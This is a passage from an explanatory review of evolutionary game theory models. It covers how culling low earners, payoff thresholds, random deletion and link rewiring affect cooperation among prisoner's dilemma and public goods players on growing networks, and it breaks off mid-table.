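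At X = 2.5 per cent, each cull deletes 25 players, and newcomers replace them in about three generations. Typically, twelve or thirteen of the 25 newcomers will be defectors. At X = 50 per cent, a cull deletes 500 players and regrowth takes 50 generations. Turnover is roughly ten players per generation in both cases, so X mainly determines how many players leave at once and how often.

The deletion rule ignores strategy, as Perc and Szolnoki say such models should. A cooperator and a defector both earn zero when all their neighbours defect, so they are equally at risk of deletion. Most deleted players are still defectors, because such a cooperator tends to copy one of the neighbours exploiting it and become a defector.

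Deleting the least fit also spares most hubs, because their payoffs accumulate over many links.

### What the culls did to cooperation

Miller and Knowles varied T from 1 to 3.5 and mostly tried values of X between 2.5 and 50 per cent, with both cooperating and defecting founders. Each point in their results is an average over the last 20 generations of each of 25 runs, which lasted 2,000 generations. Those 20 generations cover about seven cycles at X = 2.5 per cent but less than half a cycle at X = 50 per cent, so the results for large culls may depend on where in the cycle the runs ended.

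With cooperating founders, culls of less than 20 per cent produced more cooperation than growth alone at every T above 1.6. The smallest culls shown, 2.5 and 5 per cent, worked best. Miller and Knowles argue that large culls reach far enough up the ranking to delete some well-connected players, whereas small ones remove only poorly connected low earners. But at X = 0.1 per cent, when a cull deletes a single player, cooperation was no higher than with growth alone.

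Below T = 1.6, growing the network without deleting players could produce more cooperation. Cooperators can take over a network completely once it stops growing, but regular deletion and regrowth keep adding new defectors.

With defecting founders, culls greatly increased cooperation. At T = 2.2 and X = 2.5 per cent, all ten example runs switched to cooperation, compared with none under growth alone. With cooperating founders, growth alone gave very uneven results at this temptation, and defectors took over some of the runs. Such runs did not converge even when extended to 200,000 generations. With culls, most runs reached the same high level of cooperation, though at different times.

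Miller and Knowles tested whether the founders still mattered by pairing runs with cooperating and defecting founders at the same T. Under growth alone, the run with cooperating founders ended with more cooperation in 151 of the 178 pairs that did not tie, or 85 per cent. With culls, this share was between 53 and 60 per cent for all seven values of X. They conclude that founders had little or no effect when X was above 2.5 per cent, but since the share was always above half, a small effect probably remained after 2,000 generations. This could be because runs with defecting founders took longer to switch to cooperation. At values of T where cooperation could arise, more than 95 per cent of runs with cooperating founders had switched to cooperation by generation 2,000, but runs with defecting founders needed 20,000 generations to reach that figure.

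Cooperation appeared to be permanent once established. In several thousand runs, Miller and Knowles never saw a cooperative population return to widespread defection. Some runs never became cooperative, and this happened more often as T rose. In one such run at T = 2.2, the final network had fewer hubs than the nine cooperative networks from the same batch.

#### Starting from a random network full of defectors

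Miller and Knowles also applied the culls to random networks of 1,000 players with an average degree of 4. Some networks started with only cooperators, some with only defectors and some with about half of each. After 20,000 generations with X = 2.5 per cent, the share of cooperators at each T was almost identical for all three starting mixes, and far higher than on a fixed random network that started with half cooperators. At T = 2.2, the networks that had started with only defectors had developed hubs and looked scale-free.

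This does not mean that a single cooperator can convert a population of defectors, because about five new cooperators arrive in every generation, up to 100,000 over a run, and any of them may land next to another cooperator. The fixed network had no newcomers and no deletion, and its lower level of cooperation reflects both differences.

### Random deletion as a control

Miller and Knowles repeated the experiments with both kinds of founders and the same range of X, but deleted players at random. This separates the effect of constant turnover from the effect of deleting low earners specifically.

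| Deletion | Cooperating founders | Defecting founders |
|---|---|---|
| None (growth alone) | more cooperation than with random deletion | least cooperation |
| Random | least cooperation | more than with growth alone |
| Least fit | more than with growth alone above T = 1.6, if X is below 20% | most cooperation |

Deleting players at random produced less cooperation than deleting the least fit. The results of random deletion were about the same for both kinds of founders, and X made no visible difference.

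X probably did not matter because large and small culls replace about the same number of players per generation, and when players are chosen at random, a large cull is no more likely than a small one to reach the hubs. Turnover explains why the founders did not matter. At X = 2.5 per cent, a run includes more than 600 culls, and a founder's chance of surviving all of them is about one in nine million.

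Turnover by itself therefore helped cooperation when the founders were defectors, because it broke up the core of defectors they create, but hurt it when the founders were cooperators, because it destroyed hubs they had helped to build. Miller and Knowles think the damage from random deletion was limited because newcomers still preferred to link to fit players and so kept creating new hubs.

The difference in results between deleting players at random and deleting the least fit measures the effect of choosing by fitness, since everything else is the same. Choosing by fitness both removes defectors who have nobody left to exploit and protects hubs. Miller and Knowles did not try deleting the players with the fewest links, which would help to show which of these effects matters more. Newcomers attached to fit players under both kinds of deletion, so comparing the two cannot show whether deleting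 the least fit would work without that rule.

### Letting newcomers attach at random

In *A Minimal Model*, Miller and Knowles addressed the last point by comparing fitness-based attachment with random attachment, each with and without deletion of the least fit players. They used X = 2.5 per cent and ten runs per setting.

They also made deletion less strict. They repeatedly drew 1 per cent of the population at random, about ten players, and marked the least fit player in each draw for deletion, rather than ranking everyone. The first player marked comes from the least fit tenth of the population with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, so some very unfit players survive a cull and some fitter ones are deleted.

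Without deletion, random attachment gave less cooperation than fitness-based attachment when the founders cooperated. When the founders defected, random attachment gave more cooperation, as long as T was below 1.3. Random attachment does not steer new cooperators towards the defecting founders, so some of these cooperators can form clusters elsewhere.

Deleting the least fit players raised cooperation under both attachment rules and with both kinds of founders. Cooperation was highest when deletion was combined with fitness-based attachment. But deletion with random attachment produced at least as much cooperation as Poncela and colleagues' original model, so deleting the least fit players can promote cooperation even if newcomers don't prefer to attach to fit players.

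These results also make it less likely that the benefit of deletion comes entirely from protecting hubs. Under random attachment, older players have more links because they have had more time to collect them, but the number of players with a given degree falls exponentially as the degree rises, so there are no very large hubs. Deletion did not widen the range of degrees. Miller and Knowles conclude that deletion helped mainly by letting cooperators form clusters. At very high T, almost everyone defects and earns zero, so fitness-based deletion becomes random.

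Neither paper combines random deletion with random attachment, so it is unknown how much of the improvement in randomly growing networks comes from deleting low earners rather than from turnover. The nearest equivalent is Ichinose and colleagues' model with random deletion and random addition. Cooperation fell in that model, but the starting network had large hubs.

No player needs information about the whole network, so Miller and Knowles present the model as suitable for very simple organisms. Culling, however, requires comparing the earnings of players who may be far apart. In later work, they describe culls as the effect of disease, predation or food shortages, which is reasonable if such events mostly kill individuals that are already doing badly.

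### Does growth itself help?

Culls keep a network growing indefinitely, and growth itself may support cooperation. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Evolutionary game dynamics in a growing structured population*, using the donation game and the Fermi rule. Newcomers again preferred to link to high earners, this time with a probability proportional to exp(α × payoff).

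The researchers measured cooperation when the network reached 1,000 players and again 10,000 rounds later. They also reassigned strategies at random on the finished network and ran the game for 10,000 rounds. Cooperation was highest when growth ended and fell afterwards. The game with reassigned strategies produced no significant cooperation. The finished network evidently could not support cooperation without newcomers.

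A calculation for the first round shows how newcomers can help. Three cooperating founders share the 20 links of ten newcomers, so each gains about 6.7 neighbours, half of them cooperators. With its two fellow founders, a founder then has about 5.3 cooperating and 3.3 defecting neighbours and earns

5.3 × (b − c) − 3.3 × c, or about 5.3b − 8.7c.

A defecting newcomer linked to two founders earns 2b. A cooperating founder earns more than this if b/c is above 2.6, or above 5 if only two newcomers arrive per round. Fast growth therefore gives cooperating founders an early lead, although Poncela and colleagues stress that the calculation is accurate only at the very beginning.

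The 2008 model gave the opposite result for T below 2.5, with cooperation rising after growth stopped. The researchers attribute this difference to the change of copying rule, because occasional copying of less successful neighbours can greatly reduce cooperation. Miller and Knowles used only proportional imitation, so their finding that cooperation is permanent may not hold under the Fermi rule.

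### Public goods games

In *The Emergence of Cooperation in Public Goods Games on Randomly Growing Dynamic Networks*, Miller and Knowles (2016) tested deleting the least fit players in the public goods game, again with random attachment. In one version, cooperators contributed a fixed amount to every group they belonged to. In the other, they divided a fixed total among their groups, so cooperators at hubs contributed no more in total than other cooperators. The starting networks were regular, random or scale-free, with 1,000 players and an average degree of 4. Each data point is an average over 25 runs of 20,000 generations.

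Deletion and regrowth raised cooperation or left it about the same in five of the six combinations. Cooperation fell only in the scale-free network with a fixed total contribution. Deleting players and attaching new ones at random turned all three networks into the same type, with a moderately unequal degree distribution between those of random and scale-free networks. This change improved the regular and random networks but removed the scale-free network's hubs.

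When cooperators contributed a fixed amount to each group, the scale-free network lost little from the same change. Hubs had supported cooperation less to begin with, because a cooperating hub had to contribute to each of its many groups.

The final degrees do not fully explain the level of cooperation. With a fixed total contribution, networks that started out scale-free still ended with more cooperation than the others, even though their final degrees were indistinguishable. Miller and Knowles suggest that cooperation spread more easily at the start because any two players in the scale-free network were only about four links apart, compared with 125 in the regular network. The random network was not fully connected. They did not test this explanation separately.

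The researchers also grew networks from three founders. Culls made little difference when the founders cooperated, but markedly increased cooperation when the founders defected. Without culls, defectors could remain the majority even at r = 5, where a cooperator in a group of average size gets its whole contribution back.

### Is any disturbance enough?

Miller and Knowles came to suspect that choosing low earners matters less than repeatedly disturbing the network. To explore this, they added a different disturbance in *Global Network Cooperation Catalysed by a Small Prosocial Migrant Clique* (2016). In generation 300, three cooperators who were linked to each other joined a network of defectors, and one of the three made two links to it. The game was again a public goods game, with r = 4 in the runs they examined most closely.

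On random networks that began with only defectors, culls alone led most of the 25 runs to cooperation, but at very different times. The migrants alone also promoted cooperation, but to very different levels in different runs. With both culls and migrants, all 25 runs became cooperative within 200 generations of the migrants' arrival.

The migrants succeed because two of them have no defecting neighbours at first. These two raise the third's payoff enough for its new neighbours to copy it. Two migrants joined to the network by a single link were also enough, but one migrant alone was not, because it is no different from an ordinary newcomer.

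These results are weak evidence that disturbance in general promotes cooperation, although Miller and Knowles take them as support for that view. The migrants were all cooperators, so they did more than disturb the network. Random deletion, the control in the 2015 paper, is also a disturbance, and it lowered cooperation when the founders were cooperators. Disturbance seems to promote cooperation in populations that are stuck in defection and to reduce it in those that already have a structure favouring it.

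### Random departures and newcomers who copy the successful

Cooperation can thrive even when players are deleted at random, if selection acts on the newcomers instead. In *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks*, Cavaliere, Sedwards and colleagues (2011) describe a model in which players in a donation game never change their strategies. At each step, a newcomer arrives and a random player leaves with all its links, so the population stays the same size.

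The newcomer picks a role model with probability proportional to (1 + δ)^payoff, where δ is the strength of selection. It copies the role model's strategy, except when a rare mutation occurs. It then links to the role model with probability p and to each of the role model's neighbours with probability q. If the role model has ten neighbours and q = 0.85, the newcomer links to 8.5 of them on average.

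Even at b/c = 1.1, cooperators made up more than 75 per cent of the population on average across a large part of the range of p and q. At b/c = 1.5, they exceeded 90 per cent across an even larger part. They were the minority only when p was very low or q very high.

#### Collapse and recovery

Cooperation was not always stable, though. In a typical run with 100 players, b/c = 3, p = 0.6 and q = 0.85, cooperators built a dense network, and then a mutant defector invaded it. The defector's descendants took over, and the network broke into fragments. Eventually a few cooperators formed a new cluster, and the network grew back around it.

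Fragmentation follows from the way newcomers choose role models. A departing player takes away k links on average, where k is the average degree. When everyone defects, all payoffs are zero, so role models are chosen at random and a newcomer gains about p + qk links. Gains and losses balance when

k = p/(1 − q),

which is 4 for the values above. When cooperators dominate, well-connected players earn more and newcomers choose them more often, so the average degree rises beyond this level. Defectors inherit the dense network but cannot maintain it.

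Defectors invade quickly because a defector earns more than a cooperator with the same neighbours. Cooperators return more slowly because a lone cooperator earns no more than anyone else and less than any defector linked to it, so a newcomer chooses it as a role model only by luck. If that newcomer also links to it, the two cooperators raise each other's payoffs, and later newcomers become more likely to choose them.

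The value of q determines how stable and how prosperous the population is. Cavaliere and colleagues measure prosperity as the total payoff relative to that of a fully connected population of cooperators. At q = 0.6, cooperators lived in many separate groups, which defectors could not easily move between. Cooperation was stable, but players had few partners and earned little. At q = 0.75, prosperity was higher, but switches between cooperation and defection were about a hundred times as frequent. As q approached 1, the network came to resemble a well-mixed population, and defectors dominated.

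#### The threshold under weak selection

For weak selection, Cavaliere and colleagues calculated the critical benefit-to-cost ratio. They count cooperation as favoured if cooperators make up more than half the population on average. In a large population with very rare mutations,

(b/c)* = (3 + 3ν + ν²) / (ν(2 + ν)), where ν = N(1 − q).

The ratio does not depend on p. Using N = 100 as an illustration gives the following values.

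| q | ν | (b/c)* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40 | 1.03 |
| 0.85 | 15 | 1.07 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 15.8 |

Cooperation is therefore easy to sustain unless newcomers copy almost every link. The formula gives a long-run average, so it does not rule out the collapses seen in the simulations at q = 0.85.

Network density probably helps explain why cooperation can collapse in Cavaliere and colleagues' model but never did in Miller and Knowles's runs. Miller and Knowles's newcomers always made two links, so the average degree stayed near 4 however successful cooperators became. In Cavaliere and colleagues' model, cooperators' success makes the network denser, which makes it easier for defectors to invade.

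#### Where defectors do the most damage

In *Identification of influential invaders in evolutionary populations*, Yang, Benko and colleagues (2019) used the same model to find which positions allow defectors to destroy cooperation. They let a network of 100 cooperators settle, turned between 1 and 50 of them into defectors and recorded whether defectors took over. They repeated this 10,000 times for each setting.

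They chose the defectors one by one, using a score based on degree. A player's score was its number of neighbours not yet chosen, plus or minus an adjustment for neighbours already chosen. Adding the adjustment placed defectors close together around the best-connected players, while subtracting it spread them out.

With many defectors and weak selection (δ = 0.01), spreading the defectors out caused the most collapses, because links were distributed fairly evenly and each scattered defector had its own cooperators to exploit. Under strong selection (δ = 0.1), a few hubs held most of the links. Placing defectors near these hubs did more damage than spreading them out, which left some defectors with few links or none. When only a few players became defectors under weak selection and q was high, choosing them by degree or by either version of the score caused more collapses than choosing them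 at random.

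## Eliminating players whose payoff falls below a threshold

Miller and Knowles deleted a fixed percentage of players in each cull, however much those players earned. In other models, any player whose payoff falls below a survival threshold dies, and all its links are deleted. The number of deaths then depends on how much players earn, and can range from none in a prosperous population to everyone in a poor one. When a cooperator dies, its neighbours lose the payoff it gave them, which can push them below the threshold too and start a cascade of deaths.

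### How one death causes another

In an example weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5, accumulated payoffs and a threshold of 2, a defector, D, has three cooperating neighbours, A, B and C, and earns 4.5 from them. A's only other neighbour is C. C also has one cooperating neighbour outside the group, and B has two. For simplicity, nobody changes strategy and the outsiders all survive.

| Round | D earns | A earns | B earns | C earns | Who dies |
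|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 3 | dead | 2 | 1 | C |
| 3 | 1.5 | dead | 2 | dead | D |

At first, only A is below the threshold. When A dies, C loses one point, which puts it below the threshold, so C dies too. D then has only one cooperator left to exploit, so it also dies. D would have lost the same income if A and C had copied its strategy instead of dying. B survives because it never depended on D.

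Elimination raises the share of cooperators among these four players from 75 to 100 per cent, but reduces the number of cooperators from three to one. Reporting only the share would make this look like a success for cooperation, so the number of survivors matters as much as the share.

A defector is less likely to fall below a payoff threshold than a cooperator with the same neighbours, so the threshold doesn't directly favour cooperators. But any threshold above zero eliminates a defector who has no cooperators left to exploit, while cooperators can keep each other's payoffs above the threshold indefinitely.

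Wen-Xu Wang and colleagues described such cascades of elimination in 2010. In a 2011 follow-up, *Cascading failures and the emergence of cooperation*, Wang, Lai and Armbruster treated the deaths as bankruptcies and found that only cooperators survived the cascade, whatever the game or the network.

He, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Cascading Failures and the Robustness of Cooperation*, studied cascades on scale-free networks in which a player's neighbours are often linked to each other. A single defector could bring down an entire large network. Networks with more links were more vulnerable, with a lower average survival rate and a lower boundary for extinction. Extra links bring a cooperator more income, but they also put more players within reach of each defector, which evidently mattered more.

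### Three-quarters of the players die

Jeong and Yu (2018), in *Prisoner's dilemma game on complex networks with a death process*, counted both survivors and cooperators. They started with ordinary random networks with an average degree of 12 and gave each player a random strategy. Players played the weak prisoner's dilemma at T = 1.2, accumulated their payoffs and copied each other by proportional imitation. After each round, every player whose payoff was below the threshold died with probability 0.1, and no new player took its place. A player below the threshold therefore had about ten rounds on average to recover, for instance because a neighbour started to cooperate.

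Even a very low threshold produced a high share of cooperators, because it eliminated defectors surrounded by other defectors. At thresholds up to 1.2, the value of T, a defector needed only one cooperating neighbour to survive, and some defectors remained at the end. Above 1.2, a defector needed at least two, and most runs ended with only cooperators.

For most of their later experiments, Jeong and Yu used a threshold of 2.5 and recorded how many players were left.

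| Players at the start | Average number of survivors | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 4,848 | 24% |
| 30,000 | 7,366 | 25% |
| 40,000 | 9,685 | 24% |

About half of the original players were cooperators, so a network of 20,000 started with roughly 10,000 cooperators and ended with fewer than 5,000, even though their share of the population nearly doubled.

The threshold alone explains few of these deaths. At a threshold of 2.5, a player needs at least three cooperating neighbours to survive, because two give a cooperator a payoff of 2 and a defector 2.4. In a random network with an average degree of 12, only about one player in 2,000 has fewer than three neighbours, so almost everybody would have survived if everybody had cooperated. Even when half the players defect, only about 6 per cent start with fewer than three cooperating neighbours. The other deaths came later, as defection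 spread by imitation and cooperators died, both of which lowered the payoffs of neighbouring players.

#### Adding players to the survivors

Jeong and Yu then added immigrants to the surviving networks, linking them to random members and giving them the same threshold as everyone else. They measured success by the change in population divided by the number of immigrants. A value of 1 means everyone survived, and a negative value means the population ended up smaller than before the immigrants arrived.

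The population grew when there were few immigrants and most of them cooperated. Longer gaps between groups of arrivals also helped, unless as many as 30 per cent of the immigrants were defectors. If each immigrant made one of its links by preferential attachment, the network could take in considerably more immigrants. Jeong and Yu think this link helped immigrants adopt a suitable strategy.

Cooperating immigrants could also do harm indirectly. In one experiment, Jeong and Yu first added only cooperators, all of whom survived, and then added 20 defectors in two groups of ten. When the earlier immigrants had numbered more than about 7.5 per cent of the original 7,582 members, the defectors left the population smaller than it was before they arrived. Jeong and Yu conclude that immigration had made the network's structure unstable. This is probably because a long cascade had already removed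 the original members in the most exposed positions, while the newcomers had not been through one.

### Survivors who reproduce

In Jeong and Yu's model, cooperation can spread by imitation, but survivors cannot fill the places dead players leave empty. In *Binary birth-death dynamics and the expansion of cooperation*, Szolnoki, Antonioni and colleagues (2014) let survivors fill such places with offspring. Players live on a square lattice with empty sites and never copy each other's strategies. A randomly chosen player adds up its payoffs from all players within a certain distance. If the total reaches the threshold Q, the player puts an offspring with the same strategy on an empty site within that distance, if there is one. If the total falls short, the player dies and leaves its site empty.

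Cooperation did best at intermediate values of Q. When Q was very low, both strategies survived and spread more or less at random, and when it was very high, all players died. With four neighbours per player, cooperators dominated throughout the prisoner's dilemma at Q = 2, but defectors could survive alongside them at Q = 1.5.

Individual defectors still survived more easily than cooperators. At T = 1.5, S = −0.5 and Q = 2, for example, a defector needs two cooperating neighbours to survive. A cooperator with two cooperating and two defecting neighbours earns only 1 and dies. It survives with two cooperating neighbours only if the other two sites are empty. Empty sites therefore protect cooperators from exploitation and give their offspring space.

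Szolnoki and colleagues showed how much this space matters by starting some runs with players all over the lattice and others with players in only one part of it. When there was free space around the players, some cooperators at the edge escaped the defectors and spread across the lattice. Defectors could not follow because they had nobody to exploit in the empty territory, and they survived only in contact with cooperators.

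With a longer range of interaction, the starting arrangement could determine whether any players survived. In these runs each player interacted with up to 40 others, at T = 2, S = −1 and Q = 29. To survive, a defector needs 15 cooperators within range. A cooperator needs 29 if there are no defectors nearby, and 35 if defectors occupy all the remaining sites. When players filled the lattice at the start, defectors did well at first and wiped out the cooperators. The defectors then earned nothing and died out too. Reporting only the share of cooperators would not capture this outcome, because the share is undefined when no players remain.

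When the players started in a limited area, most of them died, but some cooperators at the edge formed a group large enough to reach Q and began to spread. A band of defectors followed them. The band could not become wider than the range of interaction, because defectors farther back had too few cooperators within reach.

The outcome then depended on the shape of the front. When a cooperator at the front dies, either a cooperator or a defector within range can fill its site. If the defectors curve around the cooperators, more of the players within range are defectors, so the front tends to move inwards. A closed ring of defectors can therefore destroy a cluster of cooperators and then starve, whereas cooperators can spread faster than a straight front advances.

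A threshold also does not always select for cooperation. In the snowdrift game, a cooperator and a defector together earn T + S, which can exceed the 2 that two cooperators earn. At T = 2 and S = 1 the mixed pair earns 3, and with a high Q the lattice filled with an orderly mixture of both strategies. Cooperation was therefore more common in the prisoner's dilemma, although that game is less favourable to cooperators. Szolnoki and colleagues conclude that the final state always maximises the payoff of the whole population, but this cannot hold for the runs in which every player died.

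### Replacing the players who die

Other models replace each eliminated player immediately, which keeps the population size constant. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Elimination mechanism promotes cooperation in coevolutionary prisoner's dilemma games*, found that cooperation peaked at moderate thresholds and that degrees became very unequal.

*Cooperation enhanced by the 'survival of the fittest' rule* also uses a payoff threshold. According to *Coevolution of public goods game and networks*, the rule removes players whose payoff is below a survival cost. Newcomers link to the network by a preferential rule and learn their strategies from their neighbours. Cooperation can therefore increase both through the removal of low-earning players and through the strategies that newcomers copy.

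*Coevolution of public goods game and networks* removes imitation to separate these effects. In its model, 2,000 players play a public goods game in which each cooperator divides a total contribution of 1 among its groups. A newcomer with random links and a random strategy replaces each player who earns less than the survival cost m. The table gives results for an average degree of 4. The expected payoffs, calculated with the paper's formulas, are for the start of the game, when half the players cooperate.

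| r | m | Expected payoff of a cooperator | Expected payoff of a defector | Final share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | below 50% |
| 6 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 | above 70% |
| 15 | 9.2 | 8 | 6 | above 90% |
| 15 | 9.4 | 8 | 6 | about 60% |

A cooperator's expected payoff minus a defector's is r/(k + 1) − 1, where k is the average degree. A cooperator contributes 1 in total and gets back r/(k + 1) from its own contributions, and it would receive the same amount from other players' contributions if it defected. Cooperators should therefore earn more on average, and be eliminated less often, when r exceeds k + 1. In the simulations, the boundary was slightly lower, at about r = k.

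This makes the result less impressive than it looks, because contributing is already in a typical cooperator's interest when r is above k + 1. At r = 3, where contributing still means a personal loss, the threshold eliminated more cooperators than defectors and made cooperation rarer than it would have been by chance.

The last two rows of the table show how sensitive the outcome can be to the threshold. If r is high enough and m is not too high, deletion eventually stops because everyone left earns at least m. The share of cooperators is highest at the largest m for which deletion can still stop. Just above that value, many cooperators also earn less than m, and newcomers, half of them defectors, keep replacing them. If m is so high that everybody dies in every round, the share returns to 50 per cent, the same as if nobody ever died.

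Because these models always replace dead players, the number of players does not measure the damage. The number of deaths per round would. Two populations could both have 60 per cent cooperators while one is stable and the other loses hundreds of players every round.

### No comparison with random deletion

Neither Jeong and Yu, nor Szolnoki and colleagues, nor *Coevolution of public goods game and networks* compared threshold-based elimination with random deletion of the same number of players. Their results therefore cannot show how much of the cooperation came from removing low earners and how much from losing or replacing that many players.

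The second effect could be large. If Jeong and Yu had deleted three-quarters of their players at random, the average degree would have fallen from 12 to about 3, and sparser networks often favour cooperation. Zhen Wang and colleagues raised cooperation on lattices by leaving random sites empty. In *Moderate death rates can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation* (2019), players of the weak prisoner's dilemma all have the same chance of dying, whatever they earn, and higher earners have more offspring, which occupy empty neighbouring sites. Moderate death rates can still help cooperators there. The players lost don't have to be low earners either, since *Enhance cooperation by catastrophic collapses of rich cooperators in coevolutionary networks* (2010) links higher cooperation to the collapse of successful cooperators.

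However, random deletion is unlikely to explain everything. A threshold eventually removes every defector who earns nothing, while random deletion would spare many of them, so random deletion alone probably could not leave only cooperators in most runs. Miller and Knowles ran a random control for their percentage culls and found that deleting the lowest earners produced more cooperation than deleting players at random. Because a threshold removes players in bursts, a researcher repeating that test would have to record how many die in each round and delete the same number at random in a second run.

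## Cutting links to defectors and rewiring them

Rewiring is milder than the thresholds and culls described so far because it deletes a single link, leaves both players in the game and creates a new link elsewhere. Most rewiring models target links to defectors. These models differ in who may cut a link, where the new link goes, and how often players rewire compared with how often they copy each other.

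### Defectors who leave each other

*Co-evolution of dynamical states and interactions in dynamic networks* (Zimmermann, Eguíluz and San Miguel, 2004) presented one of the earliest of these models. In it, cooperators cannot leave defectors, because only links between two defectors can change. Two defectors earn nothing from each other, so both would gain from finding a new partner. Two cooperators want to stay linked. In a mixed pair, the cooperator would rather leave and the defector would rather stay, and the model keeps the link.

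Players accumulate payoffs from the weak prisoner's dilemma and all update their strategies at once. Each copies the highest earner among itself and its neighbours, a stricter rule than proportional imitation. A player that copies a defector then has probability p of replacing its link to that defector with a link to a random player.

*Cooperation and emergence of role differentiation in the dynamics of social networks* (Eguíluz, San Miguel and colleagues, 2007) illustrates the rule with T = 1.3. A cooperator earns 2 and has a defecting neighbour that earns 2.6 by exploiting two cooperators. The cooperator copies this neighbour and becomes a defector. Their link now joins two defectors, and the new defector may drop the neighbour it just copied.

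The simulations used 10,000 players with an average degree of 8 and ran each setting 100 times. At the start, 60 per cent of the players were cooperators. On a fixed random network, the share of cooperators fell as T rose and approached zero at about T = 1.75. With rewiring, the share stayed above 90 per cent for every T between 1 and 2, even at p = 0.01. A higher p mainly made the network settle faster, in about 10 rounds at p = 1 compared with about 1,000 at p = 0.01.

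However, these averages leave out the runs in which every player ended up defecting. Such a population cannot recover, because it has no cooperators left to copy. At T = 1.6 and p = 0.01, this happened in 6 per cent of runs with 10,000 players but in 80 per cent of runs with 1,000. If cooperators made up 90 per cent of the population in the other runs, the average over all runs would be about 85 per cent for the large network and 18 per cent for the small one.

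#### Why a rule that helps defectors raises cooperation

The rule reduces the number of defectors even though it lets them look for new cooperators to exploit. Eguíluz and colleagues explain that a successful defector loses its payoff because the cooperators it exploits first copy it and then cut their links to it. Each of these new defectors links to a random player. If that player is a cooperator with a higher payoff than the new defector's other neighbours, the new defector copies it and cooperates again.

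The network stops changing when no two defectors share a link, every defector earns more than the cooperators it exploits, and each of those cooperators has a cooperating neighbour who earns more than the defector. For example, at T = 1.75, a defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 7, so each of the four keeps cooperating only if it has a cooperating neighbour who earns at least 8.

Defectors therefore still exploit cooperators in the final state. Few defectors remain, but they earn more on average than cooperators, whereas they earned less on the fixed network. According to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, the number of remaining defectors depends on the initial state.

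The arrangement also depends on a few very successful cooperators, whom Eguíluz and colleagues call leaders. In one run, about half of the 10,000 players copied the same leader, directly or through a chain of others. When the researchers forced the highest earner to defect in a run at T = 1.7, defection spread through most of the network before cooperation recovered. Hubs on Barabási–Albert networks play a similar role, but in this model the well-connected players emerged from a random network, even when all players started with the same number of links.

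Eguíluz and colleagues expected that cooperation would rise further, and that such crises would be less severe, if cooperators could drop defectors too.

### A contest over each link

In *Cooperation Prevails*, Santos and colleagues let both cooperators and defectors cut links to defectors. Both types of player are satisfied with a link to a cooperator and dissatisfied with a link to a defector, because everyone earns more from a cooperator.

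Players who disagree about a link compete for it, and the Fermi formula decides the contest. If A wants to leave B, A succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(fitness of A − fitness of B)]).

| Link between | Who is dissatisfied | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| two cooperators | nobody | the link stays |
| a cooperator, A, and a defector, B | A | A redirects the link with probability p, and otherwise it stays |
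| two defectors, A and B | both | the link always moves: A keeps its end with probability p, and B keeps its end otherwise |

At β = 0.005, a cooperator that has earned 30 more than the defector escapes with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.15)), or about 0.54. If it has earned 30 less, the probability is 0.46. In the worst case, with 30 links each and the payoffs T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, a cooperator surrounded by defectors earns −30, while a defector surrounded by cooperators earns 60. The cooperator still escapes with probability 0.39. The probability thus stays fairly close to one half at this β, and exploited players can leave despite their low payoffs.

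The player who wins the contest links to a random neighbour of its old partner. Santos and colleagues argue that people tend to meet friends of friends, and that a defector's neighbours are likely to include cooperators because the defector has also been trying to link to them. This rule also keeps the network connected, because when A replaces B with one of B's neighbours, A and B remain connected through that neighbour. A player with only one link cannot lose it.

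#### How fast players must rewire

Santos and colleagues describe the speed of rewiring by

W = the time scale of strategy change / the time scale of rewiring.

At each step, the simulation runs a strategy update with probability 1/(1 + W) and a rewiring attempt otherwise. W is therefore the average number of rewiring attempts per strategy update, and at W = 0 the network never changes. Strategy updates follow the Fermi rule, usually with the same β as in the contest over links.

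Each simulation started with 1,000 players, half of them cooperators, and each player had 30 links to random others. For each setting, Santos and colleagues ran 100 simulations and recorded how many ended with only cooperators. At b/c = 2, cooperators eliminated defectors once W exceeded about 4.

This does not require very fast rewiring. If each attempt concerns one link, there are 4,000 rewiring attempts for every 1,000 strategy updates. Each attempt involves two players, so a player has about eight of its 30 links considered for rewiring between chances to copy another player's strategy.

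Santos and colleagues compare their result with the rule b/c > k, which says that on a fixed network with 30 links per player, the benefit must be more than 30 times the cost for cooperation to be favored. The comparison is not exact, because the rule assumes death-birth updating and their players copy by the Fermi rule. Their simulations at W = 0, where the network is fixed, are a better baseline. In these, defectors won the prisoner's dilemma, as expected in a well-mixed population. Everything else in the model was the same, so rewiring must have caused the change.

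The critical W rose with the number of links per player, which Santos and colleagues varied from 10 to 40, because a player with more links has more to correct. Lowering β reduced the critical W. Payoffs then had less influence, so poorer players, who are often exploited cooperators, survived longer and won more contests. Lowering β for copying alone or for the contest alone also helped cooperation.

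#### Hubs that rewiring creates

All players began with the same degree, but rewiring made degrees very unequal, especially near the critical W. Below this value, defectors wiped out the cooperators before they could gain many links. Near it, a few cooperators survived, and players looking for better partners competed to link to them, which turned them into hubs. Well above it, many cooperators survived and shared the incoming links, so the largest hubs were smaller.

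Hubs therefore help cooperation most when it is close to failing. Their influence is weaker at such a low β, though, and cooperation was not highest when the hubs were largest, so the separation of cooperators from defectors must matter too.

The rule treats cooperators and defectors alike, but cooperators still end up linked to each other because links between two cooperators are the only ones that neither player wants to cut.

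### How link lifetimes change the game

If links between cooperators last longest, a cooperator spends more of its time with cooperators than a defector does. In *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak (2006) worked out the effect of these differences in how long links last when links change much faster than strategies.

Take all possible pairs of one type, such as all pairs of two cooperators. Pairs without a link form one at rate a, and existing links break at rate g, so that a link lasts 1/g on average. Let φ be the share of possible links that are active. The share stops changing when as many links form as break, or

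a(1 − φ) = gφ, which gives φ = a/(a + g).

In one of the paper's examples, links form at the same rate, a = 0.16, for every type of pair. Links between cooperators break at rate 0.1 and links between a cooperator and a defector at rate 0.8, so 62 per cent of the possible links between cooperators are active but only 17 per cent of those between cooperators and defectors.

When links change fast, a player is linked to every other player for part of the time between its strategy updates. Its payoff from each of them is then the ordinary payoff multiplied by the fraction of time the link is active.

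| | From each cooperator in the population | From each defector in the population |
|---|---|---|
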